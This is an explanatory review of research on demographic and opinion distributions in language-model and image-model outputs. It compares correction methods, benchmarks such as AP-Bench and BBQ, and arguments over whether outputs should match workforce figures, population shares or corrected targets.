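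In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues asked four small models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, for the sex of workers in British and American occupations, 100 times per occupation. Adding the desired percentages to the prompt moved the answers further from the target in 11 of 16 comparisons. Telling the models to follow real-world statistics made the match worse in all eight comparisons.

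A likely reason is that models answer each request with no record of their other answers. A model told that "90% should be male" can therefore follow the instruction only by choosing at random, with a 90% chance of male. As the coin-flip tests showed, tuned models tend to give the likelier answer every time instead.

### Preference tuning with a separate control for variety

In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues replace the single KL coefficient of ordinary preference tuning with two, α for variety and β for closeness to the reference model, and maximise

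average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

Here H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's outputs. H(π, π_ref) is the *cross-entropy*, which is high when the tuned model writes things the reference model finds improbable. Setting α equal to β gives back the ordinary objective. If a share p of raters prefers an output y to its one alternative, the optimum is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

The table applies this to a base model that makes 80% of its developers men, with β = 0.1.

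| α | Men, if raters are indifferent | Men, if 55% of raters prefer the man's profile |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary tuning) | 80% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 85% |
| 1 | 53% | 58% |

A larger α keeps a slight preference from eliminating women from the output, but it also pushes the base model's own split closer to even. If 80% was already the right figure and the raters were indifferent, Soft Preference Learning would make the match worse. Slocum and colleagues show that α = 1 gives "proportional representation", but the proportions are those of the raters' preferences, weighted by the reference model. These need not reflect how many developers are women.

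Soft Preference Learning worked well as a way to increase variety. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, and collected 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They compared three measures of diversity with three of quality, giving nine trade-offs. Soft Preference Learning beat plain temperature changes on all nine, and beat every sampling method they tried on six of them. In 100 stories about doctors, it varied details such as the doctor's name and sex, and damaged the wording much less than a high temperature did.

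Variety also helped on the hardest school maths problems. With 128 attempts at each problem, the method beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a raised temperature by 4%. Standard DPO was better on easy and medium problems. Quality declined as α rose, though the text never became mostly nonsense, and the best settings were well below α = 1.

### Fine-tuning on the desired distribution

Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training data, so developers can train on examples in the proportions they want. Skobelev, Fithian and Han tested this in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* with four small models and three large surveys of public opinion. They measured variety with a *collision ratio*, the probability that two of a model's answers match divided by the probability that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers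 vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

Before fine-tuning, three models were too narrow on every survey, with median ratios from 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, had a ratio close to 1. On programming problems, compared with the structure of people's solutions, two models were too narrow and two were too varied. Mode collapse is therefore common but not universal, and a method that always adds variety would have made the two overly varied models worse.

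Fine-tuning on human answers brought the models closer to 1, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, all 12 combinations of model and survey were within 10% of 1. Smaller datasets could move a model away from 1, as when Qwen3.5-2B went from 0.99 to 2.22 on one American survey before it recovered.

Like entropy, the collision ratio doesn't show which answers are common, so a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the proportions are right. Before any fine-tuning, for example, Qwen3.5-2B's answers were almost exactly as varied as people's, yet their median total variation distance from people's answers was at least 0.318, the lowest starting figure for any model on any survey. After fine-tuning on all the data, the median distances were between 0.057 and 0.109. Distances also fell when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with people whose answers were not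 used in training. Here fine-tuning improved both variety and proportions, but it needed thousands of real answers.

By contrast, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that models wrote less varied stories the more ordinary instruction examples they trained on. This is compatible with the previous result because instruction examples are much less varied than the text a base model learns from. Asking for several stories at once increased variety, but the stories were still less varied than those from the base models.

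Springer and colleagues propose a way to preserve the base model's variety. During the original training, they put a short note before each document, listing features such as its topic and setting. During post-training, the model learns to write good responses that fit such notes, but this training doesn't change how it generates the notes themselves. In use, the model first writes a note and then a response that fits it, and its notes are as varied as its original training text.

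On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in diversity between an ordinary fine-tuned model and the base model. Fixing an existing model with this method requires new training on annotated documents. The method preserves the training text's proportions as well as its variety, so if that text underrepresents female developers, the stories probably will too.

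### Training towards explicit percentages

Jiang and colleagues train the model directly on the target percentages. They add a *steering token* for each option, such as men or women, which the model produces before its answer. One part of the training minimises the KL divergence between the tokens' probabilities and the target percentages. The other part rewards answers that fit the token and penalises answers that don't. In use, the model samples a token and continues from there.

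The table gives the results for US occupations from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The figures are total variation distances from the target, averaged over occupations.

| Method | Short answers, real shares | Short answers, even shares | Stories, real shares | Stories, even shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Percentages in the prompt | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
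| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| DPO | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Steering tokens | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

For short answers, the steering tokens worked well against both targets. They barely affected the model's general abilities, and its school maths score fell only from 81.4% to 81.1%. Most of the benefit carried over when the researchers trained models on British occupations and tested them on American ones. DPO did very badly with the even target. Its distance of 0.50 means that every worker in an occupation had the same sex. Its training pairs favoured men and women equally often, so in theory it should have left the original ratio unchanged, but like the small model that learned to answer only "1", it ended far from its optimum.

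In stories, the steering tokens made no difference to the characters' sex. Jiang and colleagues think the models' associations between sex and occupation are harder to override in longer texts. The method did make the stories' emotional tone more balanced, so it can work in long texts. But a company that tested only the short answers would wrongly conclude that it had fixed its stories.

### Dividing up a batch of images

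A more direct approach is to choose the sex or ethnicity outside the model and write it into each prompt. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built such a system for images. The user picks a type of target, and a language model looks up the relevant population figures, with sources and a confidence score. The system then writes a separate prompt for each group and gives group i a number of images

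N_i = round(q_i × N)

where q_i is the group's share of the target and N is the size of the batch. If rounding leaves an image over, it can go to the group with the largest remaining fraction.

In Nizam and Davis's example for "doctor", the language model returns 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The table applies these figures to a batch of 20 images. The intermediate target averages the figures with an even split. The extreme target gives 80% to a chosen group, here Black doctors, and divides the remaining 20% among the other groups in proportion to their original figures.

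| Target | White | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved figures | 11 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Intermediate | 8 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Even | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Extreme | 2 | 1 | 16 | 1 |

Fixing the number of images for each group removes random variation in the mix. If each image were drawn independently from the retrieved figures, about 30% of batches of 20 would contain no Black doctor, while the allocation guarantees one. But with a single image, rounding gives a White doctor every time, so a service that makes one picture per request would have to draw the group at random.

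Nizam and Davis tested the even, intermediate and extreme targets on 30 occupations, with 50 images for each occupation and target. They measured skin tone rather than ethnicity. In high-status jobs, an even target raised the share of the two darkest of six skin types from under 2% to 30%. Across four image generators, the squared distance from an even mix of light, medium and dark skin fell by 69% to 91% on average.

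Two older methods made the mix of skin tones less even than it was with no correction. One of them, EntiGen, produced dark skin in 78% of its images of high-status workers, compared with 33% in an even mix. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions rarely mention light skin, so asking for it changes an image very little, while asking for dark skin changes it a lot. Such an overshoot would count as a success under a measure that only checked for an increase in dark-skinned people.

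The system's language model can retrieve wrong figures, and an even split between ethnic groups isn't the same as an even split between skin tones. Nizam and Davis also didn't check whether naming a group changes other things in the picture, such as clothes or surroundings.

Allocation also controls only the attribute that someone allocates. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tried to improve simulated survey answers by giving the model the traits of 100 real respondents to each question. This made the mix of sex, age, race and party right, but the pooled answers were no closer to the real results than with a generic set of personas.

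### The cost in historical accuracy

Diversity instructions can make pictures of the past less accurate, as they did in Gemini before Google suspended its images of people. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this loss of accuracy in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, using 756 fact-checked test cases about real historical groups. The instructions put more racial and gender groups into DALL·E 3's images but made the mix of people less true to history. Accuracy improved when a language model first recalled or looked up who had been involved and added those facts to the prompt. The inaccuracy therefore seems to come largely from applying one instruction to every prompt, and a system that checks the context first can avoid some of it.

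Explicit allocation doesn't remove this problem, and could make it worse. Nizam and Davis used 36 prompts, none of them historical. When their system finds no reliable population figures, it spreads the images evenly over six skin types. That works as intended for "a smiling person". A request for Vikings might well trigger the same rule, because no census of Vikings exists. The system would then produce the wrong mix in every batch.

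## Arguments over the right target

Every corrective method needs a target. A company that corrects nothing still releases a model that produces some mix of men and women in each job, so the choice of target matters even to companies that would rather not choose.

### Guessing about a real person

The best argument for sharpening comes from prediction. Suppose a system has to guess the sex of a real software developer and knows nothing else about the person. A share p of developers are men, and the system answers "man" with probability q. Its chance of being right is

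pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Raising q by one percentage point changes this chance by 2p − 1 points, which is an improvement whenever men are the majority, so the system should then answer "man" every time. Doing so beats guessing in proportion (q = p) by (1 − p)(2p − 1). That is 4.5 percentage points in a profession that is 55% male and 12 points for developers (80% versus 68% in the bet on a developer's sex).

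This argument is sound for tasks with a correct answer, such as choosing a masculine or feminine noun when translating a news report about a real developer. Even then, it assumes that only the total number of mistakes matters, not how they are distributed. A model that always answers "man" makes all of its mistakes about women, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

When a model invents a developer, it also invents the developer's sex, so there is no fact to match. Zheng and colleagues say that no single output of this kind is an error. Without errors to count, the calculation above has nothing to maximise. Only the whole set of invented developers can resemble the profession more or less closely.

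A version of the argument still works if the model is predicting what the *user* wants. People in the image search study tended to pick a picture of the majority sex for a business presentation, so a model that always drew the majority sex might please most of them. But the relevant data would then be users' preferences rather than labour statistics. Many users presumably don't mind either way, and those who do can specify the sex in the request.

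The most common answer is easier to justify when someone asks for "a typical developer". Even so, choosing the majority value for every detail can produce an unusual person. If 80% of developers share the majority value on each of five unrelated traits, only 33% have all five majority values (0.8⁵).

### The case for matching the workforce

The case for matching is strongest when the output stands in for real people. Van der Linden and colleagues note that designers and product developers already use generated people in their research. If a company tests a parental leave policy on 100 simulated developers, about 20 should be women. If 85 were, the company would get a false idea of which needs are common. Medical students have to learn the sex ratio of a disease, which is a reason for generated practice cases to match it.

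Accuracy also matters for people who encounter many fictional workers in generated text and images without meaning to study them. A set of housekeepers that is half male hides the fact that women do most of this work. Touileb and colleagues argue that a realistic description of society includes such disparities, and they treat census figures as ground truth.

Matching should also appeal to people who worry about companies steering opinion, which is the concern behind the US executive order. Anyone can check the output against a published table, and the company doesn't have to decide how often people *ought* to see each group. But the company still has to choose a country, a year and a job category, and it can keep those choices secret. Disclosing them would address the worry about a hidden agenda, and so would disclosing the choices behind any other target.

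The main objection is that workforce figures record the results of past barriers. Van der Linden and colleagues call the US labour statistics a descriptive baseline and warn that matching them can make inequities look natural. Zheng and colleagues make the point more precisely with a model by Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, in which differences between groups can arise at several steps:

- People are born with some potential.
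- Upbringing and schooling turn it into abilities.
- Tests and CVs measure those abilities imperfectly.
- Employers decide whom to hire.

The 20% figure for female developers results from all these steps together. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from each of hiring discrimination, schooling and free choice. Even if researchers could separate these causes, people with different theories of justice would disagree about which ones are unfair.

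This shows that using a labour statistic as a target needs a justification beyond the statistic itself, but accuracy still has value. A documentary about sexism in the software industry would mislead viewers if half the developers in it were women. Zheng and colleagues accept that matching the workforce's composition doesn't necessarily endorse its causes, and they allow it when someone has a reason to want a faithful picture. They object to assuming that aim when nobody has stated it.

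### Accurate generalisations

Some philosophers argue that a belief based on accurate statistics can still be faulty. In *Beyond accuracy*, Munton (2019) argues that accurate generalisations about demographic groups can involve a flaw in knowledge or reasoning that also affects generalisations nobody finds offensive.

An accurate figure can mislead if people apply it to conditions in which it wouldn't hold. Someone who knows that 20% of developers are women might conclude that the share would be 20% under any system of schooling and hiring. Generated profiles that match the workforce don't prevent this mistake, because they reproduce the percentage without its causes. A sentence explaining those causes could prevent it, whereas changing the percentage would make the figure false.

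In the 2020 chapter *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu considers someone who assumes from a person's skin colour that the person is a member of staff. Basu holds that this is morally wrong, and asks what follows if past discrimination has made the assumption statistically well supported. The mistakes in such cases also repeatedly affect the same people.

The example involves a real person whom the guess can wrong. A model that invents a staff member hasn't misjudged anyone, so the objection applies directly to a system that guesses a job from a photograph and only indirectly to one that writes stories, since stories and pictures can reinforce the assumption. When a model makes nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, it gives readers false evidence for a stereotype. Matching the workforce would remove the exaggeration but leave the true part of the stereotype, which is the subject of Basu's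 harder case.

### The case for a corrected target

People who want a corrected target often argue that visibility matters. Van der Linden and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people were less likely to think they could enter a profession if they didn't see themselves represented in it, and that role models who defied stereotypes raised motivation and confidence. They suggest that readers could interpret a surplus of women in high-status jobs as aspirational. Experiments with images have found that people's beliefs shift soon after viewing, but none measured career choices.

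Visibility is a much better argument against exaggerating base rates than against matching them. In the labour statistics that van der Linden and colleagues used, 15% of engineers are women. Someone who sees 20 engineers from a model that matches this share has a 96% chance of seeing at least one woman (1 − 0.85²⁰). If the model makes only 1% of engineers women, the chance falls to 18%. So if the aim is for girls to see that women can be engineers, matching mostly achieves this. An even split needs a further reason, such as a worry that three women among 20 engineers look like exceptions. For very small groups, there is a stronger case for showing them more often than their real share, because even exact matching often leaves them out of a set of outputs.

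Munton (2021), in *Base rate neglect in the service of modal knowledge*, argues that there can be sound reasons for misrepresenting a base rate, based on knowledge rather than fairness. Her examples are children's books and rules that restrict gender stereotypes. People want to know both what the world is like and what it could be like, and Munton argues that these aims can conflict. A child whose books all reflect today's workforce might learn who engineers are but get a false idea of who could become one.

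The argument for departing from real-world base rates works well for children's fiction, since few people read it to learn labour statistics. It is a poor fit for simulated survey respondents because their only purpose is to resemble actual people. It also doesn't settle how large the departure should be. A book can avoid the conflict by showing a female engineer and mentioning that most of her colleagues are men.

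One objection to correction is that it misinforms. A reader who sees mostly female developers in a model's output might conclude that women no longer face barriers in the field. Van der Linden and colleagues connect this to "diversity washing", in which an organisation signals inclusiveness that its real proportions don't support. A model can also show a group more often and still give its members stereotyped roles, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

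The other objection is that someone has to choose the correction. "More diversity" doesn't say how much more, or for whom. Zheng and colleagues write one simple family of corrected targets as

P_corr(a) = ω_a P_pop(a) / Σ ω_b P_pop(b)

where P_pop(a) is group a's share of the population, ω_a is the weight that someone gives the group, and the sum runs over all groups. Suppose a group is 10% of the population and gets a weight of 3, while everyone else keeps a weight of 1. Its target share is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9), or 25%. A target of 30% would take a weight of about 3.9. Nothing in the idea of correction favours one of these numbers over the other, or determines whether the extra places should come from all the other groups or only from the largest.

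Group size isn't a sound basis for the weights either. White people are 7% of South Africa's population and Black Africans are 82%, according to the census figures that Zheng and colleagues use, so a rule that boosted every small group would boost White South Africans. Basing the weights on disadvantage instead would require evidence about power, exclusion and history in each country. Zheng and colleagues don't oppose such corrections, but they decline to infer one from a general wish for diversity.

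### Four commitments

Zheng and colleagues describe what anyone would have to justify before using a distribution as a target. They open with the example of US chief executives invented by models, of whom 77% to 100% were women, depending on the model. The table shows how many percentage points these shares are from three possible targets.

| Comparison | Women | Surplus at 77% | Surplus at 100% |
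|---|---|---|---|
| Current US chief executives | 33.0% | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| US residents | 49.8% | 27.2 | 50.2 |
| Equal categories | 50.0% | 27.0 | 50.0 |

All three comparisons agree that these models wrote too many women, although they disagree about how many too many. For a model that made 40% of its chief executives women, they would disagree about the direction as well. That model would have 7 points too many women compared with real executives and about 10 too few compared with residents. Collecting more outputs wouldn't settle the matter, and neither would better statistics. Zheng and colleagues call this the missing-target problem. They argue that the evaluator has to make four commitments:

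1. *What to assess, and for what use.* They count the main characters in repeated outputs and ask how often different kinds of people appear in a role, in a portrayal of present-day society. Their prompts don't ask for a historical scene, a simulated workforce or a text for a particular audience.
2. *Whose representation counts.* The evaluator must name a population, state what makes someone a member and explain why their presence or absence matters for this use.
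3. *How to divide representation among those people.* Even after choosing a population, the evaluator needs a reason to weight its members equally or unequally.
4. *Which data to use.* A census or survey has to measure the chosen population reasonably well, in categories that fit the outputs.

Zheng and colleagues' second commitment leads them to population shares. "A CEO in the United States" mentions a place and a role, and official statistics exist for each. They argue that the place identifies the society the output portrays, and that it matters whether members of that society can appear in the role. The demographic mix of current chief executives covers only people who have already obtained the role, so using it would build the results of schooling, hiring and promotion into the target. They therefore exclude it unless the declared aim is fidelity to the workforce.

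They then give every resident the same weight, w, because nobody has defended a reason to do otherwise. If n_a residents belong to group a and N people live in the country, the group's target share is

w n_a / (w N) = n_a / N

which is its share of the population. The role doesn't appear in the formula, so the target is the same for every job. Women should be 49.8% of invented American chief executives, nurses and cleaners alike.

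### Equal persons and equal categories

For sex, weighting people equally gives almost the same target as weighting categories equally, because women are about half of the population. For religion and ethnicity, the two rules give very different targets. Zheng and colleagues use figures with seven religious categories, in which Egypt is 95% Muslim and 5% Christian. Weighting those categories equally would make only one in seven invented Egyptians Muslim and one in seven Buddhist.

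The result of the equal-category rule also depends on how finely someone divides the population. Suppose groups A and B each get half of the target. If a statistician splits B into B1 and B2, each of the three categories gets a third, and B's total rises from 50% to 67% although the population hasn't changed. If each person has equal weight instead, the shares of B1 and B2 add up to B's old share.

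The result of equal representation depends on how people are grouped, and real classifications differ considerably. The benchmark's US figures have eight ethnic categories, including one for Asian people, so giving each category an equal share would make 12.5% of invented Americans Asian. The Canadian figures have 13, with separate ones for South Asian, Chinese, Filipino, Southeast Asian, Korean and Japanese people. Those six groups would together make up 46% of invented Canadians, compared with about 16% of the actual population. A company that promises "equal representation" should therefore publish its list of groups.

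### AP-Bench

Zheng and colleagues built the AP-Bench benchmark to measure how much the choice of target changes an assessment. Six models wrote about six roles (doctor, nurse, engineer, teacher, chief executive and cleaner) in 12 places, in either a short story or a character description. Half of the prompts required a gender, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation for the character. With 30 samples of each combination, this gave 51,840 outputs.

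The score is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which compares each of two distributions with their average:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

With base-2 logarithms, the measure runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The main results average the scores for ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, and use only the prompts that required these details.

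The six models scored between 0.508 and 0.606 when measured against population shares. A model that matched the population exactly would almost never have scored above 0.033 by chance. The same outputs scored slightly better, between 0.462 and 0.558, when measured against equal categories. The difference in these averages is small because large changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. Changing the target moved the score for an individual combination of model, place, role, format and attribute by 0.279 to 0.355 on average.

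The researchers then asked how often changing the target would change a pass-or-fail verdict. They tried pass marks at divergences of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and didn't claim that any of them marks the limit of fairness. With the three attributes weighted equally, 12.8% to 40.0% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model and the pass mark. Verdicts changed in both directions, although the outputs were the same.

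Much of the high overall divergence comes from sexual orientation, where the models scored between 0.776 and 0.933. This divergence can't exceed the total variation distance, so scores that high mean each model made fewer than a quarter of its characters straight, compared with a real share of 94% to 98% in the six places with usable data. The prompts required an orientation, so the scores are a poor guide to ordinary stories, but they are good evidence that the choice of target matters.

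A smaller analysis used US stories from prompts that didn't require the details, and compared the characters' gender with workforce figures instead of population shares. The average divergence rose by only 0.03 to 0.06, but the divergence for individual roles changed by 0.14 to 0.17 on average, up for some and down for others. For example, using workforce figures reduces the gap for an all-female set of nurses from 50 points to about 13, and increases it for an all-female set of engineers from 50 to 85.

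Zheng and colleagues don't treat any of these scores as a finding of unfairness. To do so, they would also have to claim that unfairness *is* distance from the best-justified target and that the measured score approximates that distance. More samples would reduce random error in the score, but they wouldn't show that census data capture the right population or that nobody can defend a better target.

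### Whether a place name selects the residents

The argument for matching population shares depends on the premise that naming a place in a prompt makes that place's residents the relevant public. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt doesn't entail this. They list other candidates, including citizens, the intended audience, speakers of a language and the people who use the product.

"A CEO in the United States" literally means one of the people who run American companies, not any resident of the country. The premise behind a population target therefore has to rest on a view about what such outputs are for. If they are meant to portray a society in which anyone might hold any role, everyone in that society plausibly has a stake in who appears. But a population target needs a declared aim just as much as a workforce target does, where the aim is workforce fidelity. Zheng and colleagues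 arrive at population shares partly because they declared a use that suits that target.

Applying one target to every role also gives some odd results. Most prisoners are men, but the rule would make about half of all invented prisoners women. It would also make half of all housekeepers men, which hides who does a badly paid job. Zheng and colleagues allow targets to vary by role if someone defends them. This would let most invented prisoners be men, but someone who favors matching workforce figures could make the same case for chief executives.

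Residents also include children, who can't run companies. Limiting the population to adults would hardly change the figure for women, but it could change the figures for ethnicity and religion where younger people differ from older ones. A target based on people qualified for the role would differ more from one based on all residents, and would bring back some of the effects of unequal schooling. Zheng and colleagues say such a target would have to be justified separately.

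The premise does not determine the target when the prompt names no place, as in "Write a story about a nurse". The language of the request might indicate the intended audience, or it might only be the language the user speaks. In a preliminary test of one model with matched prompts, women were 68% of the characters in English and 43% in Chinese. Whether that difference is a fault depends on whether English and Chinese readers are different audiences.

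The argument is therefore best read as conditional. If the aim is to portray a society without tying roles to groups, and every resident counts equally, then a model should show groups in proportion to their share of the population. The argument doesn't establish that a person who types an ordinary request wants this, or that a company owes it to them.

### Opinions

The same dispute arises over opinions, where the base rates come from surveys instead of labour statistics. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls a model *distributionally pluralistic* with respect to a population if it gives each answer as often as people in that population do. If 60% of a country's adults support a policy and 40% oppose it, 100 separate answers from the model should split about 60 to 40.

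Sorensen and colleagues argue that ordinary preference tuning fits models to an average person and so treats disagreement as noise. They consider distributional pluralism crucial when a model simulates a population, for example to test a survey before giving it to real people. They don't recommend it everywhere, because random variation is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

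Sorensen and colleagues describe limits to matching a population's distribution of opinions. A model that does so will often express a common opinion even if it is harmful. Developers could allow only reasonable answers, but they would then have to decide which answers those are. Suppose 50% of people give answer A, 30% give B and 20% give C. If a developer rules out C, the model's answers become 62.5% A and 37.5% B, and the fifth of the population who chose C are no longer represented. Sorensen and colleagues also ask whose opinions a general product such as ChatGPT should match, and point out that many open-ended questions have no survey data.

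Matching real-world rates is harder to defend when a model gives opinions than when it invents workers. One fictional developer is usually as good as another, but a person who asks for advice doesn't want an answer picked at random. If the model happens to give the minority view, the user can't tell how many people share it. Researchers running a simulation don't have this problem because they look at the whole set of answers.

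*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) criticises distributional pluralism with an argument much like the objection to workforce figures. It draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu to argue that power, social position and institutions shape the distribution of people's values, and it concludes that not every expressed preference should have weight. A survey can be accurate and still record the effects of unequal influence. But anyone who gives some opinions less weight for that reason has to say which ones, how much less and why, as with a corrected target for jobs.

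### When the use is unknown

Many of these disagreements shrink once the use is clear. The table gives a plausible comparison group for several uses.

| Use of the output | People it should resemble |
|---|---|
| Testing a product on simulated developers | Developers in the market where the product will be sold |
| Practice cases for medical students | People who have the disease |
| A story set in Germany in 1943 | People in those roles at that time |
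| Pictures of the range of people in a country | Its residents |
| A book meant to widen children's ambitions | A corrected mix that the publisher can defend |

Nizam and Davis decline to say which target is correct, because people can reasonably disagree. Their image system records the user's choice of target so that others can check how closely the images follow it. This works for a user who has thought about the question, but most people who want a picture of a doctor probably haven't.

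Tying the target to the use also lets companies declare whichever use fits their model's existing output. A company whose model makes 20% of developers female could say that it aims to match the workforce, while one whose model makes 50% female could say that it portrays society. Zheng and colleagues admit that their framework doesn't prevent this. If companies publish the declared use, outsiders can at least compare it with how people use the product.

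A model that receives only the prompt "Write a profile of a software developer in the United States" has no information about whether the profile is for a product test, a novel or a classroom. Over many requests, it will still produce some share of women unless it leaves out the developer's sex or asks the user. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the right target is the workforce figure of 20% women and a 30% chance that it is an even split. If the penalty for a mismatch grows in proportion to the distance from the right target, the best single policy is 20%, the more likely target. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance, the best policy is the weighted average, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 50, or 29%. The best default therefore also depends on how much worse large mismatches are than small ones.

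Some defaults are bad whether the target is the workforce share or the population share. Women are 20% of developers and about 50% of the population, so a model that makes 5% or 85% of developers women is outside the range between the two targets. Moving to the nearer target would bring it closer to both. The same is true of a model that makes 99% of nurses women, since women are 87% of nurses. Someone could still defend a share outside the range as a correction, but would have to explain why it is needed and how large it should be. Where several targets are defensible, Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results across them instead of a single score.

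A company that builds a product on a model often knows how the product will be used, even when the model lacks that information. A publisher of bedtime stories or a maker of medical training software can choose a comparison group in advance, state it in the product's standing instructions and count how often each kind of character appears in the output. A general chatbot serves all of these uses, so its developer has to pick a default that will be wrong for some of them.

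## Telling the user that the request leaves the choice open

A model that can't tell which target applies doesn't have to settle a developer's sex silently. The user often knows what the profile is for, so the model can point out that the request leaves the choice open. With "Write a profile of a software developer in the United States", it could do this in several ways:

- *Ask a question.* Before writing, it asks whether the developer should be a man, a woman or non-binary.
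- *State the assumption.* It writes about a woman and adds that the request didn't specify the developer's sex and that it can change this.
- *Offer several versions.* It writes one profile of Daniel and one of Maria.
- *Use neutral wording.* It writes about "the developer" and "they", and leaves out the first name.
- *Give the real percentages.* It adds that women are about 20% of US software developers.

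With a stated assumption or a percentage, the model still decides whom to write about. The percentage may not influence that decision, since tuned models can state a distribution correctly and still give the same answer every time.

### Ambiguous pronouns

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, tested whether models mention an ambiguity without being asked. Each test sentence contained a stereotypically male job, a stereotypically female job, and a pronoun that could refer to either person. In one example, a doctor phoned a nurse "because she was late", and the model had to identify who was late. Each sentence had four versions, covering both orders of the jobs and both "she" and "he". A model that relied on gender stereotypes would therefore give a different pattern of answers from one that always picked the subject of the sentence, or always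 picked the nurse as the likelier person to be late.

Four models from 2023 each answered every version in 15 such sets three times, for 180 answers per model. Only 5% of the answers mentioned the ambiguity. The models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". When names made the correct answer clear, as in "John, the nurse", 97–99% of the answers were right, even though half of these sentences went against the stereotype.

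After each answer, Kotek and colleagues asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three models answered yes in 64%, 82% and 85% of cases, and the fourth in only 26%. Most of the models could apparently recognise an ambiguity that they hadn't mentioned. But the question is leading, so some of the yes answers may have come from a tendency to agree with the user. Asking the same question about the sentences with names, where the right answer is no, would have tested this.

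The models' explanations were often wrong. One model's explanation for taking "he" to mean the professor was that "professor" was the closest noun. When the same sentence used "she", its explanation was that "teaching assistant" was the closest noun. So when a model states an assumption, the user can easily check what it assumed, but the reason it gives may be false.

Kotek and colleagues also compared the models' choices with people's ratings of how male or female each job seems, and with US labour statistics. For "he", the choices correlated more strongly with the ratings (Kendall's tau of 0.67) than with the statistics (0.50). For "she", the correlations were 0.49 and 0.46, a gap as small as those Chen and colleagues later found in stories.

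A model has more reason to point out ambiguity when asked who a pronoun in a sentence refers to than when asked to write a story about an invented person. Whoever wrote the sentence presumably had one person in mind, so a confident guess can be wrong.

### Newer models

Some newer models avoid the choice until a prompt forces them to make it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four vision-language models on images of workers whose sex was unclear. When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen and InternVL models nearly always wrote "the person" or declined to state a sex. When asked to guess "male" or "female", the models showed strong defaults, and all four labelled every firefighter male. For florists, a model could write that women typically do such work and then answer "male", which is the less likely answer and misrepresents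 the occupation. Makeup artists were the only workers the models consistently labelled female.

These defaults lean towards men, while recent models' stories contain a surplus of women, so a model's default may depend on the task. The forced guesses show that neutral wording can coexist with a strong default, though they don't show what the same models would write in a story.

Models don't always use neutral wording either. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), almost all of 22 language models overused "she" for stereotypically female jobs and mostly used "he" for stereotypically male ones. *ProText* (2026) gave models long texts about a person and checked whether the models added gendered words. One text about a social worker didn't indicate the person's sex, but the model's version introduced "her" and "lady". For vaguer descriptions, such as "healthcare worker", the models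 assumed a man more often than a woman. Adding a sex to an existing text is a plain error, because it adds a claim that the original didn't make.

### Scoring "unknown" as the right answer

*BBQ* (2021), the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, rewards models for answering "unknown" when a question doesn't give enough information. A question might mention a man and a woman in a waiting room and ask which of them is bad with computers. The options are the man, the woman and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, "unknown" is always correct. Another version adds a sentence that gives the answer, and the model then has to name the right person. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) reports that the benchmark has 58,492 questions.

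Researchers report accuracy and a separate bias score. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) calculates the score for ambiguous questions as

bias score = (1 − U / N) × (2S / (S + A) − 1)

where U is the number of "unknown" answers, S the number that fit the stereotype, A the number that go against it, and N the total. The table applies the formula to invented results for 100 questions.

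| Unknown | Fits the stereotype | Goes against it | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0% | 0 |
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 0% | 0.60 |

A model that guesses at random gets the same perfect bias score as one that always answers "unknown". (The second bracket is undefined when every answer is "unknown", but such a model counts as unbiased.) *Beyond Bias Scores* warns of "vacuous neutrality" in small models, which can look unbiased for reasons like this. Reporting accuracy on the ambiguous questions reveals the guessing.

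Detecting a model that answers "unknown" to everything requires a separate check of its accuracy on questions that do contain the answer. *BharatBBQ* (2025), an Indian version of the benchmark, treats "unknown" answers to those questions as a weakness in question answering and excludes them from the bias score.

The last row of the table shows that the formula treats an even split as ideal. If the stereotype is that developers are men, a model whose guesses matched the US workforce would therefore score 0.60.

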